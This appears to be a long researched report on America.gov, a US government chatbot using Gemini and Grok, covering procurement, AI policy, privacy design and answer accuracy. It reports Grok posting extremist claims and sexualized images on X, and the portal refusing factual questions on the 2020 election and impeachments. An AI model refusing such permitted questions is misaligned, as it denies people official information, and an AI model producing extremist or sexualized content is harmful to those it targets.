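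GSA could also have bought the models through USAi, its own platform, which gives agencies access to models from several companies and helps them choose one for a given task. Agencies pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. Or a contractor could have placed the orders, since the OneGov rules let an agency authorize its contractor to buy at the negotiated prices. The purchase might then be one line in a much larger contract and hard for outsiders to find.

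Agencies buying at OneGov prices must still follow the usual purchasing rules, including getting quotes and documenting that they gave suppliers a fair opportunity. If GSA used OneGov for America.gov, it should have a file showing how it chose Gemini and Grok over the alternatives.

### Security authorization

According to its purchasing page, GSA requires cloud suppliers to have, or be in the process of getting, authorization from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. FedRAMP sorts services into low, moderate and high levels based on how much harm a breach could do. The supplier documents its security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and each agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk for its own system.

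The Google deal includes cloud products authorized at the FedRAMP High level. The 2025 xAI agreement offered only an "upgrade path" to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP, which suggests that the basic 42-cent product was not authorized at the time. xAI may have obtained authorization since, or America.gov may reach Grok through another company's authorized cloud.

Authorization shows that a service protects data to a known standard. It does not test whether a model gives the right passport fee.

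### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

Two OMB memorandums from April 2025 cover how agencies use and buy AI. The first, M-25-21, has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This category covers access to government services, among other areas. An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements for systems already in use, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

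Whether America.gov falls under these rules is debatable. The chatbot explains how to apply for a benefit, and an agency makes the decision, so GSA could reasonably argue that no decision rests on the chatbot's output. But a widow who reads, wrongly, that she does not qualify for survivor benefits may never apply. She would then lose the money with no agency decision to appeal.

The argument for exempting the portal will weaken once people can apply through it. If the AI only copies an address into a form, agency staff still make every important judgment. If it chooses which form a person needs, or tells people they are ineligible before they can apply, it comes much closer to meeting the definition.

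M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a list of their AI uses each year and identify the high-impact ones. GSA's 2025 list predates America.gov, so the next edition should show how GSA classifies the chatbot.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases. Under it, contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. How long suppliers keep visitors' questions is a separate matter. The memorandum also directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere. Keeping two models working could help America.gov avoid that dependence.

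### The July 2025 order on ideological bias

Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, is that models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

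One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in pictures. Gemini did this in February 2024. Google apologized and paused the feature that generated pictures of people.

OMB's guidance followed in December 2025. Agencies have to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and get basic materials from the supplier, including a description of the model, its acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance generally doesn't require suppliers to disclose a model's weights. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model.

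GSA included the principles in a draft clause for its AI contracts, then revised the clause after complaints. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections in August, both to the principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. A company can test whether a model gives the right passport fee, but it can't easily guarantee neutrality, because people disagree about which answers on immigration are neutral and the customer judging them is a government with its own political views.

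The order also targets the companies that supply models, but much of what visitors read on America.gov depends on the operators' instructions. GSA could buy two models that satisfy both principles and then instruct them to favor one side or avoid a subject. Publishing the instructions would let people check for this.

### Objections to Grok

Critics of the government's use of Grok have mostly pointed to the chatbot's posts on X, Musk's social network. In May 2025 it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions, which it said broke company policy, and promised to publish the instructions and monitor replies around the clock. Two months later the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized for its "horrific behavior" and removed the code it blamed. It said the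 code was separate from the underlying language model and had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by X users.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, led a coalition that asked OMB in August 2025 to keep Grok out of the federal government, arguing that it failed the July order's tests of truthfulness and neutrality. FedScoop noted that the OneGov agreement followed reported delays after controversies at xAI.

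GSA did not respond to these criticisms in its announcement at the signing. Josh Gruenbaum, who then headed its purchasing arm, said GSA valued xAI for "dedicating engineers" to help agencies adopt Grok. Musk said xAI had the "most capable AI models in the world".

Around the turn of the year, X users got Grok to produce sexualized pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Critics again called for a federal ban.

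These incidents are weaker evidence about America.gov than about X. The portal's chatbot answers from government pages, so extremist posts should not reach it, and nobody has reported that it makes pictures. If xAI's explanation for July 2025 is right, the language model itself was not the main problem. But the explanation also shows that a small change outside a model can greatly alter what it writes, and America.gov has its own instructions, which its operators can edit within hours. xAI has repeatedly failed to catch such changes before the public did, so GSA has reason to test every new version of Grok before using it, and the same precaution makes sense for Gemini.

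House Judiciary Democrats (2026) have raised a different concern, about Trump's own use of Grok. In a letter to Trump on October 28, 2026, they cited reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and had asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. They called the technology "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" and asked Trump to preserve his exchanges with chatbots as presidential records.

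The letter's evidence of error is a military intelligence report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo because its author had relied on "an AI chatbot". The letter does not name the chatbot, so this is not evidence about Grok in particular. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) noted that no evidence shows Grok determined the Venezuela operation. The letter is also not direct evidence of whether Grok can explain how to replace a Social Security card.

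Musk's links to the people behind America.gov raise the question of whether Grok was chosen on merit. Gebbia and Coristine both came to the studio from DOGE, and Gebbia joined the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, in 2022. None of this shows that anyone favored Grok, and GSA has sold it to agencies on much the same terms as its rivals. Ordinary purchasing records, such as the quotes GSA received and any tests it ran on competing models, would answer the question.

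## Privacy, from anonymous questions to signed-in accounts

A question typed into America.gov goes to the site's operators and then to a model from Google or xAI. Visitors don't have to give a name, but a question can identify them if it mentions, say, a small town, a job and a rare illness. At launch, the operators addressed this in a short privacy notice above the chat, which FedScoop quoted.

### The launch notice

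The site encourages visitors to be specific, but in the notice it asks them to "share only what's needed". People can do both by describing their situation without identifying themselves. A widow who asks about survivor benefits should mention her age and how long she was married, because the rules depend on both. Her name and Social Security number can't improve the answer, because the chatbot has no access to her file. Visitors who assume that a government chatbot can look up their records may enter those details anyway.

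The site may also use a visitor's approximate location. Websites usually estimate this from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and usually indicates a city or region. Location reveals little about someone who asks a common question, but a question from a rural county about benefits for the family of a police officer killed last month may identify one household. It is unclear from the quoted notice whether Google and xAI also receive the location.

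The next statement is that America.gov's "AI providers do not retain your prompts or responses". A prompt is the text sent to a model. This policy is stricter than some AI companies' ordinary terms. *LLMs & Privacy*, a page by Kagi, a search company that gives its customers access to many models, lists how long AI companies keep prompts from outside software. It gives 30 days for both OpenAI and Anthropic, or two years for prompts that Anthropic flags. GSA or its contractor may therefore have had to negotiate special terms with Google and xAI. The contracts would show whether those terms have exceptions, for example for suspected abuse.

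A company still receives a question even if it deletes it later. GSA gives a stronger assurance for USAi, its platform for federal employees, where the companies that supply the models "do not have access to prompts, responses, or uploaded documents". GSA manages the platform that hosts those models. America.gov may use a similar arrangement, but its notice contains no such promise.

The retention statement also covers only the AI companies. None of the quoted clauses limits what GSA, the National Design Studio or a hosting contractor may keep. The operators probably need some logs to detect attacks. They also let visitors rate answers, and a bad rating is of little use without the question.

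The studio's earlier websites give people a reason to ask about those logs. *Tracking the National Design Studio*, a critical research site by AltNDS, describes software on studio-built sites that captured what people typed before they deleted it and tied their activity to IP addresses. According to AltNDS, the software was removed in June 2026, soon after The Guardian asked the White House about it. All of this happened before America.gov launched, so it is not evidence that the portal records visitors the same way.

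### The two-hour cache

The last clause of the notice covers the cache, which stores answers temporarily. The site can resend a stored answer for up to two hours, which saves the time and cost of generating a new one. It labels each stored answer with a hash, a short code calculated from the question, "rather than storing the prompt text".

A good hash function is quick to calculate but practically impossible to run backward. A common one, SHA-256, turns text of any length into a code of 256 ones and zeros, and changing one character produces a completely different code. A thief who copied the labels could not read the questions from them, but could guess a question, calculate its hash and check whether it was on the list.

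This works well when there are few possibilities. Suppose a prompt consists of the words "My Social Security number is" and nine digits. Nine digits allow one billion combinations, though the rules for valid numbers reduce this to about 889 million. The table shows roughly how long a thief who knew the wording would need to try all one billion.

| Type of hash | Thief's equipment | Time for one billion guesses |
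|---|---|---|
| Fast, without a key | Laptop making 10 million guesses a second | 100 seconds |
| Fast, without a key | Graphics card making 10 billion guesses a second | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliberately slow, without a key | One processor taking 0.1 seconds per guess | About 3 years |
| Deliberately slow, without a key | 1,000 such processors | About 28 hours |
| With a long secret key | Any, as long as the thief lacks the key | Guessing is not practical |

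A fast hash without a key would hide the number for less than two minutes. Deleting the label after two hours doesn't help if a thief has already copied it.

With a keyed hash, the operators mix a long secret number, the key, into the calculation. Identical questions still produce identical codes, so the cache works as before, but a thief without the key can't test guesses. The operators could still test them, and so could an intruder who stole both the key and the codes.

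The protection for guessable questions thus depends largely on whether America.gov's hash has a key. The launch notice, as FedScoop quoted it, doesn't specify this, and the White House did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions about privacy. GSA could safely disclose whether a key exists, because that information wouldn't help anyone find the key.

The Social Security example is close to the worst case. Most people phrase a question in their own way, and a thief would have to guess the exact wording and punctuation. The site's suggested questions are easy to guess, but they contain no private information.

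The stored answers may be a bigger weakness than the labels. The site has to be able to read an answer to send it again, so it can't hash the answers as it does the questions. A reply that begins "Since your husband died in March and you are 61" repeats the details that hashing the question was supposed to protect. Encrypting the stored answers would help. The operators could also cache only the answers to suggested questions, which contain nothing personal.

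The cache also adds to any delay in collecting agencies' updates. If an agency corrects a page at noon and the portal collects the new version at 3 p.m., an answer stored at 2:59 can still reach users until 4:59. Emptying the cache after each collection would remove the added delay, but the site would have to pay for more new answers.

### Rampart, the studio's privacy filter

Removing personal details before a question leaves the visitor's device would solve several of these problems. The studio has built a tool called Rampart to do this. Groot and Coristine released it as open-source software in June (*Introducing Rampart*, 2026). Coristine was later America.gov's lead engineer.

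Rampart runs in the browser. It uses fixed rules to find information with a regular structure in a message, such as Social Security numbers, phone numbers and bank account numbers, and a small language model to look for names and street addresses, which rules can't list in advance. Rampart replaces what it finds with labels, so "My name is Maria Garcia" becomes "My name is [GIVEN_NAME] [SURNAME]". The browser keeps the real details for a short time and can put them back into the chatbot's reply. In the studio's examples, the person's income, town and ZIP code stay in the message because the answer depends on them.

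The whole filter is 14.7 megabytes, which takes about 12 seconds to download on a slow 10-megabit connection. OpenAI's comparable filter is about 2.8 gigabytes, and Groot and Coristine estimate it would take 38 minutes. In their test on 30,000 examples in seven languages, Rampart caught 98.4 percent of the private terms, OpenAI's filter caught 97.4 percent, and Amazon's caught 63.8 percent.

The comparison probably favors Rampart, because the studio trained it on other examples from the same dataset, while its rivals may not have had practice with that style of text. If a message contains five private terms and Rampart independently misses each one 1.6 percent of the time, about 8 percent of such messages will reveal at least one. The published score also doesn't measure how often Rampart removes words that the chatbot needs. Groot and Coristine call Rampart an early "alpha" product and a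 first line of defense.

Rampart would fit America.gov well. It covers English, Spanish and French, the languages in which visitors can speak their questions. It would also fix the worst case for the cache, because every version of the Social Security prompt would become the same text, ending in "[SSN]", and produce the same hash.

It is unclear whether America.gov uses Rampart. The studio's post on Rampart came out three months before the launch and doesn't mention the site. The operators' claim that they remove personal details from uploaded PDFs could refer to Rampart, another filter or software on their own servers. To check whether a filter on the device removes names from typed questions, a visitor could enter a made-up name and use the browser's developer tools to see whether the browser sends it unchanged.

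### What signing in would change

Today the operators mostly receive questions from people they can't name. Once people sign in with Login.gov and complete transactions, the portal could connect their questions to their identities and the benefits they receive.

A man on disability benefits might ask whether a few hours of paid work would affect his payments, then sign in a week later to change his address. If the operators store both requests under one account, an investigator could treat the question as a sign of fraud, although the man was only trying to learn the rules. People who expect this may stop asking, and some will then break a rule by accident. An immigrant who asks about an expired visa has even more to fear.

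Linking also has advantages. A signed-in portal could save a half-finished form or point out a benefit that someone has missed. This requires the person's account and application, but not every question they have ever asked.

For a basic account, Login.gov's *Our Privacy Act Statement* lists an email address and a way to authenticate, such as a phone number. Agencies can ask for more security, and a service that requires identity proofing also needs details such as a Social Security number. Login.gov encrypts stored account information so that its help center can't read it. But even without that information, a record of which services someone visited, and when, can be revealing.

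Tracking on Login.gov has also raised concern. In mid-September, Kimery reported that the service had begun giving browsers a lasting identifier and attaching it to analytics data that included IP addresses and device information (*Login.gov adds persistent browser ID as government pushes universal federal sign-on*, 2026). Two days after America.gov launched, Kimery contrasted the identifier with the portal's privacy pledge (*America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*, 2026).

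A lasting identifier is a number that lets a website recognize the same browser on later visits. It contains no name, but the user supplies one by signing in. Browsers normally let a website read only the identifiers it set itself, so America.gov should not be able to read Login.gov's. But GSA runs both sites and could match their logs by IP address and time, or use one analytics system for both. The identifier makes tracking easier, but it isn't evidence that GSA has matched anyone's questions to an account.

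Sites can have ordinary reasons to use an identifier. *New user interface*, a Login.gov help page, explains that people may see different designs while staff test changes made with the studio. Such tests usually need an identifier so that each person keeps seeing the same version.

Another reason is fraud. *Login-dot-gov explores more device fingerprinting to combat fraud, AI agents and bots* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA was looking for better ways to recognize devices. Fingerprinting identifies a device by a combination of features, such as its screen size, fonts and browser version. It can expose a laptop that opens 200 accounts, each in a different name. It also identifies the devices of honest users, who can delete a stored identifier but can't easily change a fingerprint.

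According to *USA.gov privacy and security policies*, OMB guidance from 2010 lets agencies use cookies and measure traffic as long as they are open about it and don't compromise visitors' privacy. America.gov's operators could limit the risk by keeping the question box anonymous even for signed-in users, unless they choose to save a conversation. The operators could also store the two sites' logs separately and delete them quickly.

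### Privacy law and GSA's documents

The Privacy Act will apply more clearly once users can sign in, because, as GSA notes, its rules cover files that an agency searches by name or another identifier. An application saved under a user's account probably falls within these rules, while a log of anonymous questions sorted by date probably doesn't, even if some questions contain names. For records the rules cover, GSA would have to publish a notice, and people could ask to see and correct their own.

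The act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a foreign student who uses the portal has no rights under it. Agencies can also disclose records without consent for any "routine use" listed in the published notice, if that use is compatible with the reason for collecting the data. A broadly worded notice could allow a lot of sharing.

A privacy impact assessment explains what personal data a system collects, why, and how the agency protects it. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires one for many systems that handle identifiable information about the public. According to a summary on the IT Law Wiki, OMB's guidance also calls for an assessment when an agency merges databases in ways that raise new privacy concerns. A portal that fills in one form with data from several agencies could easily meet that test, even if each agency keeps its own files.

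GSA uses a short review, called a "privacy threshold analysis", to decide which documents a system needs. 18F's staff handbook told teams to begin with this review, which can lead to a full assessment, a notice about records, or both. A later GSA handbook tells teams to submit significant changes, such as collecting new types of information, and to recertify the analysis every year. GSA should therefore review America.gov again before people can sign in.

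GSA produced full privacy assessments for related systems, covering Login.gov in March (GSA, 2026) and its own use of USAi in June (GSA, 2026). It is unclear whether GSA has published one for America.gov. The Login.gov assessment covers the sign-in service, not the questions that people ask a chatbot, so it can't substitute for one. It also predates Kimery's first report on the browser identifier by about six months.

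The first version of America.gov will receive personal information even though it doesn't ask visitors who they are, because visitors can upload letters from the IRS and many will type in personal details despite the notice. GSA could argue that this version needs no full assessment because it doesn't ask for identity. But GSA assessed USAi, which serves federal employees, and the case for assessing a chatbot for the whole public is at least as strong.

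AltNDS reported before the launch that none of the 12 studio programs it examined had a privacy impact assessment or a Privacy Act notice about records. The legal requirement for these documents may depend on whether the studio counts as an agency or as part of the president's staff. Since 1971, courts have asked whether a White House office has real authority or only advises. AltNDS argues that an office that runs websites does more than advise, but no court has ruled on the studio.

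This matters less for America.gov as long as GSA, which is clearly an agency, holds the data. It would matter if the studio kept logs or copies on White House systems. A published assessment could rule that out by naming every office and contractor with access.

OMB's general rules on AI leave gaps too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared them with ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified in agencies' use of AI. The rules addressed two, staff skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight. They also don't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider.

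The Federal Records Act is a reason to keep conversations, even though deleting them quickly would protect privacy. Someone who loses money because of a wrong answer may also need proof of what the chatbot wrote, and if the operators keep nothing, that person will need to have saved a copy. GSA could let visitors download a dated copy of an answer, while GSA itself keeps only anonymous samples for checking accuracy, with deletion dates approved by the National Archives.

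### Fears of a central record of citizens

Civil liberties groups were worried about federal data long before America.gov opened. In June 2025, Guariglia and Trujillo (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* that the administration was working toward a single searchable "super database", which officials might be able to query using AI.

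Ten days after the launch, the EFF also published *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, in which Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) describe three waves of what they consider unlawful consolidation. First, DOGE gained access to agencies' data. Then agencies shared records with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and later the government tried to use data to purge state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo argue that combining data leads to mistakes and abuse, and that people who fear this may withdraw from public life. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 after similar abuses, including enemies lists and spying on activists.

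Another group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sued ahead of the midterms to stop what it called a "master database" of US citizens. It argues that the database violates the Constitution, the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. AltNDS reports that in June 2026 a federal judge struck down changes to SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status and citizenship. By then, officials had used SAVE to screen 67 million voter registrations.

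Login.gov adds to these fears because people use the same account for many programs. Nevins (2025), in *Login.gov and the Uncertain Early Life of America’s National Digital ID*, called it a nationwide digital ID and noted that it was already the only way to access a growing number of government programs. National identity systems have long worried many American conservatives and civil libertarians. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Trump Launches America.gov, New “Front Door” to the Digital State*, covered the launch for The New American, a right-wing magazine linked to the John Birch Society.

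Gebbia replies that America.gov is "private by design". The phrase usually means engineers limit data collection from the start instead of adding protections later. Parts of the first version fit this description, since visitors need no account and, according to the notice, the cache does not store the text of their questions. The order behind the portal also rules out a central system of records. At launch, though, the White House did not immediately give FedScoop more detail on how the site protects privacy.

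The critics' examples involve other projects and don't show that America.gov collects a file on each visitor. A portal doesn't need a central database, as Estonia's data exchange shows. But storing records separately protects people only if the records are hard to search together. An official who could look up a person's Login.gov account and see their passport, tax and benefit files would have much the same power as the owner of a single database. The rules on who can search the files, why, and how searches are recorded therefore matter more than where the files are stored.

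### The March 2025 order and the audit of DOGE

The administration has also pushed to make records easier to share. In March 2025, Trump signed the White House order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). It required agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allows, and to remove internal guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified records.

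There is a good case for some data sharing between agencies, because separate files make it easier to claim benefits under conflicting details and mean that honest people must report the same change several times. A newly married person, for example, can submit a single marriage certificate only if agencies share it. That person starts the exchange and knows its purpose, whereas under the March order officials with legal grounds can start one without the person's knowledge.

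The America.gov order's ban on a central system of records applies to the portal's unified access, so it doesn't undo the March order. An agency might receive a person's new address through America.gov and later share it with immigration authorities under a separate agreement. To prevent this, the portal's rules would have to limit what agencies do with the data after receiving it.

An audit published on launch day shows how hard it can be to check such limits from outside. GAO spent 18 months reviewing the access of DOGE teams at six agencies, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). It found that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies: the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Education Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. GAO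 could not determine how much access the teams had because the agencies gave it incomplete information.

The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information on DOGE's access. NOAA's general counsel questioned GAO's authority to do the audit. Three other agencies withheld answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The CFPB gave more detail than most, confirming DOGE's access to eight systems. Its limited training records showed that six DOGE members had received a privacy briefing and four had finished security training.

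According to FedScoop, GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had made DOGE's staff protect personal data, but it did not conclude that DOGE had misused the data. Many of the systems were for managing staff, money, contracts and grants, rather than paying benefits to the public. Democratic members of Congress requested the audit, but the agencies' refusal to answer is a problem regardless of who requested it.

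The audit covers DOGE, not the studio or GSA, though Gebbia and Coristine worked for DOGE before they built America.gov. It is relevant mainly because several of the portal's privacy promises can only be checked from the inside. Visitors can't see whether Google deletes a prompt, whether the hash has a key or who reads the logs. GSA could let GAO inspect the contracts, code and logs before sign-in begins in 2027. The agencies that connect to the portal would also have to cooperate, including Veterans Affairs, which holds some of the most sensitive records that people may one day reach through it.

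## How accurate and how neutral the answers are

The order behind America.gov promises accurate AI, but neither GSA nor the White House appears to have published an accuracy figure. Nearly all the outside tests on record come from the site's first two days, September 29 and 30, 2026. Most were by journalists checking whether the chatbot would contradict Trump. Their tests provide a good deal of evidence about that, but much less about whether people get correct instructions for tasks such as replacing a Social Security card.

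### Tests of everyday questions

On launch day, Scribner asked the site a question about investing for a child. TechRadar published a hands-on review, *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, the next day. Both gave impressions of the site but did not score its responses against known answers.

In the largest early test, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 health questions, including some about autism and vaccines. On September 30, Gounder reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that some answers were right and others wrong.

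The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, was more positive, saying "initial analyses" had found the answers generally evidence-based and backed by government records, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. The quoted remarks don't include the number of questions or errors.

A handful of journalists' questions can't establish an error rate, because reporters pick questions that might produce a story, while most visitors probably ask about cards, forms and offices. The sample is also too small. Even if someone had drawn 37 questions at random from everything visitors ask, and every answer had been right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8 percent.

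### Five ways a cited answer can fail

America.gov's links let readers check an answer, but they help much more with some errors than with others. The examples below are invented but use real rules.

| Failure | Example | What the reader finds at the link |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated source | The answer takes last year's passport fee from an old news release | The same wrong fee, perhaps with an old date |
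| Source misread | The page allows three replacement Social Security cards a year and ten in a lifetime, but the answer allows ten a year | The correct limits |
| Right rule, wrong person | A newly married woman with an eight-month-old passport gets the steps for a paid renewal, although she can usually change the name free in the first year | A correct page about somebody else's situation |
| Missing condition | A widow learns that survivor benefits can start at 60, but not that remarrying before then usually blocks them | The condition, if she reads far enough |
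| Unnecessary refusal | A first-time voter asks how to register, and the chatbot declines because the question mentions an election | Possibly no link at all |

Misreadings of a source are the easiest errors to catch, while errors from an outdated source are harder to catch because the page matches the answer. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reports that the chatbot called the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump" at launch. It may have used an outdated page, since the phrase would have been correct on one written between 2021 and 2025.

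Chatbots carry a particular risk of applying a rule to the wrong person because they select the procedure for the user. On an agency's website, readers choose between "renew" and "change a name" themselves, and may notice that neither fits.

### What tests of similar models found

The best recent evidence comes from questions about voting. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six companies' models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five containing a false or misleading claim. In June 2026, they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

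For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible mistakes in the answers being tested, and seven analysts scored those answers. An answer whose main point was right still did not count as accurate and complete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or lose their vote.

In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions passed, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or false. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84 percent and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 66 percent. If America.gov used these versions and they performed the same way there, a visitor would be about twice as likely to get a flawed answer from Grok as from Gemini.

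The pass rate in Spanish was 55 percent. Gemini's score fell by more than 20 percentage points and Grok's by 10. Most of the overall drop came from missing details, not false statements. These results matter for America.gov because it accepts spoken questions in Spanish.

Many errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. Some answers also suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

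Answers were more complete when the researchers asked about a specific rule. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the exception. America.gov is therefore right to encourage specific questions, but people often don't know which detail to ask about.

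The two most accurate models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Of the sources that GPT-5.5 cited, 95 percent were government pages, compared with 38 percent for Gemini, so citing official sources was not a reliable sign of accuracy. A lack of citations was a much worse sign, since only about a third of the answers without any were complete.

These figures could understate how well America.gov performs, because the researchers chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, and newer models may do better. They could also overstate it, because election officials and nonprofits publish far more guidance on voting than most agencies do on a small benefit. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that chatbots may do worse on less visible government business.

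Health answers have looked worse, at least from older models. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test that gave five chatbots, including Gemini and Grok, 50 questions each on subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and cancer. GOV.UK Chat, which works more like America.gov, reached 90 percent accuracy in the UK government's own tests. A flawed-answer rate of 10 to 30 percent would not be surprising for America.gov, but that is a guess based on other systems.

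### The 2020 election answer and the refusals

On launch day, the chatbot answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. Reporters then tried other subjects where Trump disagrees with official records. For *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Weissert (2026) and two Associated Press colleagues compared the answers with the president's statements, the law and the findings of earlier reviews. For *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, published in a newsletter critical of Trump, Legum (2026) asked the chatbot about claims from Trump's recent speeches. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes tests by several Axios journalists in different places.

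The table gives a selection of the answers. All are from September 29 except the one on inflation, which is from the next day.

| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the 2020 election | Official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the result | Weissert |
| A third term for Trump | The Constitution bars electing anyone president more than twice | Weissert |
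| Climate change | Recent warming comes largely from human emissions | Weissert |
| Barack Obama's birthplace | Hawaii | Lotz |
| Grocery prices | No sharp fall since January 2025 | Legum |
| Whether the US requires 72 childhood shots | No; federal guidance covers 14 diseases before age two, and some shots combine vaccines | Legum |
| Whether Americans pay the world's lowest drug prices | Official data do not show this | Legum |
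| Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, according to the official price index | The Straits Times |

These answers agree with the official record, but some others needed closer checking. Trump claimed that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden, and the chatbot cited 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law for family farmers. Legum treated this as a refutation. Trump's number looks far too high, but the answer covers only one year and leaves out farms that filed under other chapters.

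The Associated Press also asked about presidential pay, because Trump says he was the first president to give up his salary. The chatbot listed George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy as earlier examples, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Hoover and Kennedy gave their pay away, so Trump is wrong. But Washington, by most accounts, offered to serve without a salary and then accepted one. The reporters don't mention this, perhaps because they were looking for contradictions of Trump rather than mistakes.

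During Trump's launch speech, the chatbot began refusing questions about the 2020 election result, his impeachments and his felony convictions. That afternoon it also refused the question about grocery prices, which it had answered in the morning. By evening it was answering such questions from Legum again.

The answers were just as inconsistent the next day. At about 9:15 a.m., Lotz asked who won in 2020, and the portal refused to provide "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden won. Another colleague, in Florida, got one response to "Who won the 2020 election?" and a different one to a question about what federal sources say on the subject. By the time Axios published the story that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again.

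Some headlines state as fact that the chatbot was changed deliberately. Fortune's headline on an Associated Press story says the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the story reports only that the answers changed. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relies on CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale, who reported more cautiously that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot. The White House told reporters it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. GSA did not immediately answer Axios' questions about its restrictions.

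Part of this has innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former technology official at the Office of Personnel Management, told Lotz that a question may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political. Because models generate text partly at random, a model can then answer the question one time and refuse it the next. Gemini and Grok may also have different limits, and some users may have received stored answers.

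These explanations fit the differences between users better than they fit the timing, since the refusals spread to several subjects within hours of the first embarrassing reports. Most likely, the operators added a vague instruction to avoid politics, which the models applied inconsistently, and later loosened it. This is an inference, because no outsider has seen the instructions. It also doesn't establish whether anyone wanted to protect Trump or just to keep the site out of the news. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the restrictions could be bringing answers into line with what the president or his party wants.

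The original answers, by contrast, need no special explanation. In the voting study, the six models rejected 91 percent of the false or misleading claims put to them in English. Gemini gave noncommittal answers to 18 percent of these questions and Grok to no more than 4 percent, so a site that uses both could well seem inconsistent even if no one changed its instructions.

### What neutrality could mean

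When America.gov's chatbot declines to give the result of the 2020 election or to confirm that Trump was impeached twice, it withholds official information it was built to provide, even if refusing every political question may look safest for a website that the president controls. The National Archives publishes the electoral votes, and Congress's records show both impeachments. The site also excludes campaign and party information, which is sensible because taxpayers should not have to fund advice on how to vote.

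A ban on politics also has no clear limits. Grocery prices are an ordinary statistic, but they become a political subject when a president makes a claim about them. If the site avoids every subject that officials argue about, officials can keep a fact off the site just by disputing it.

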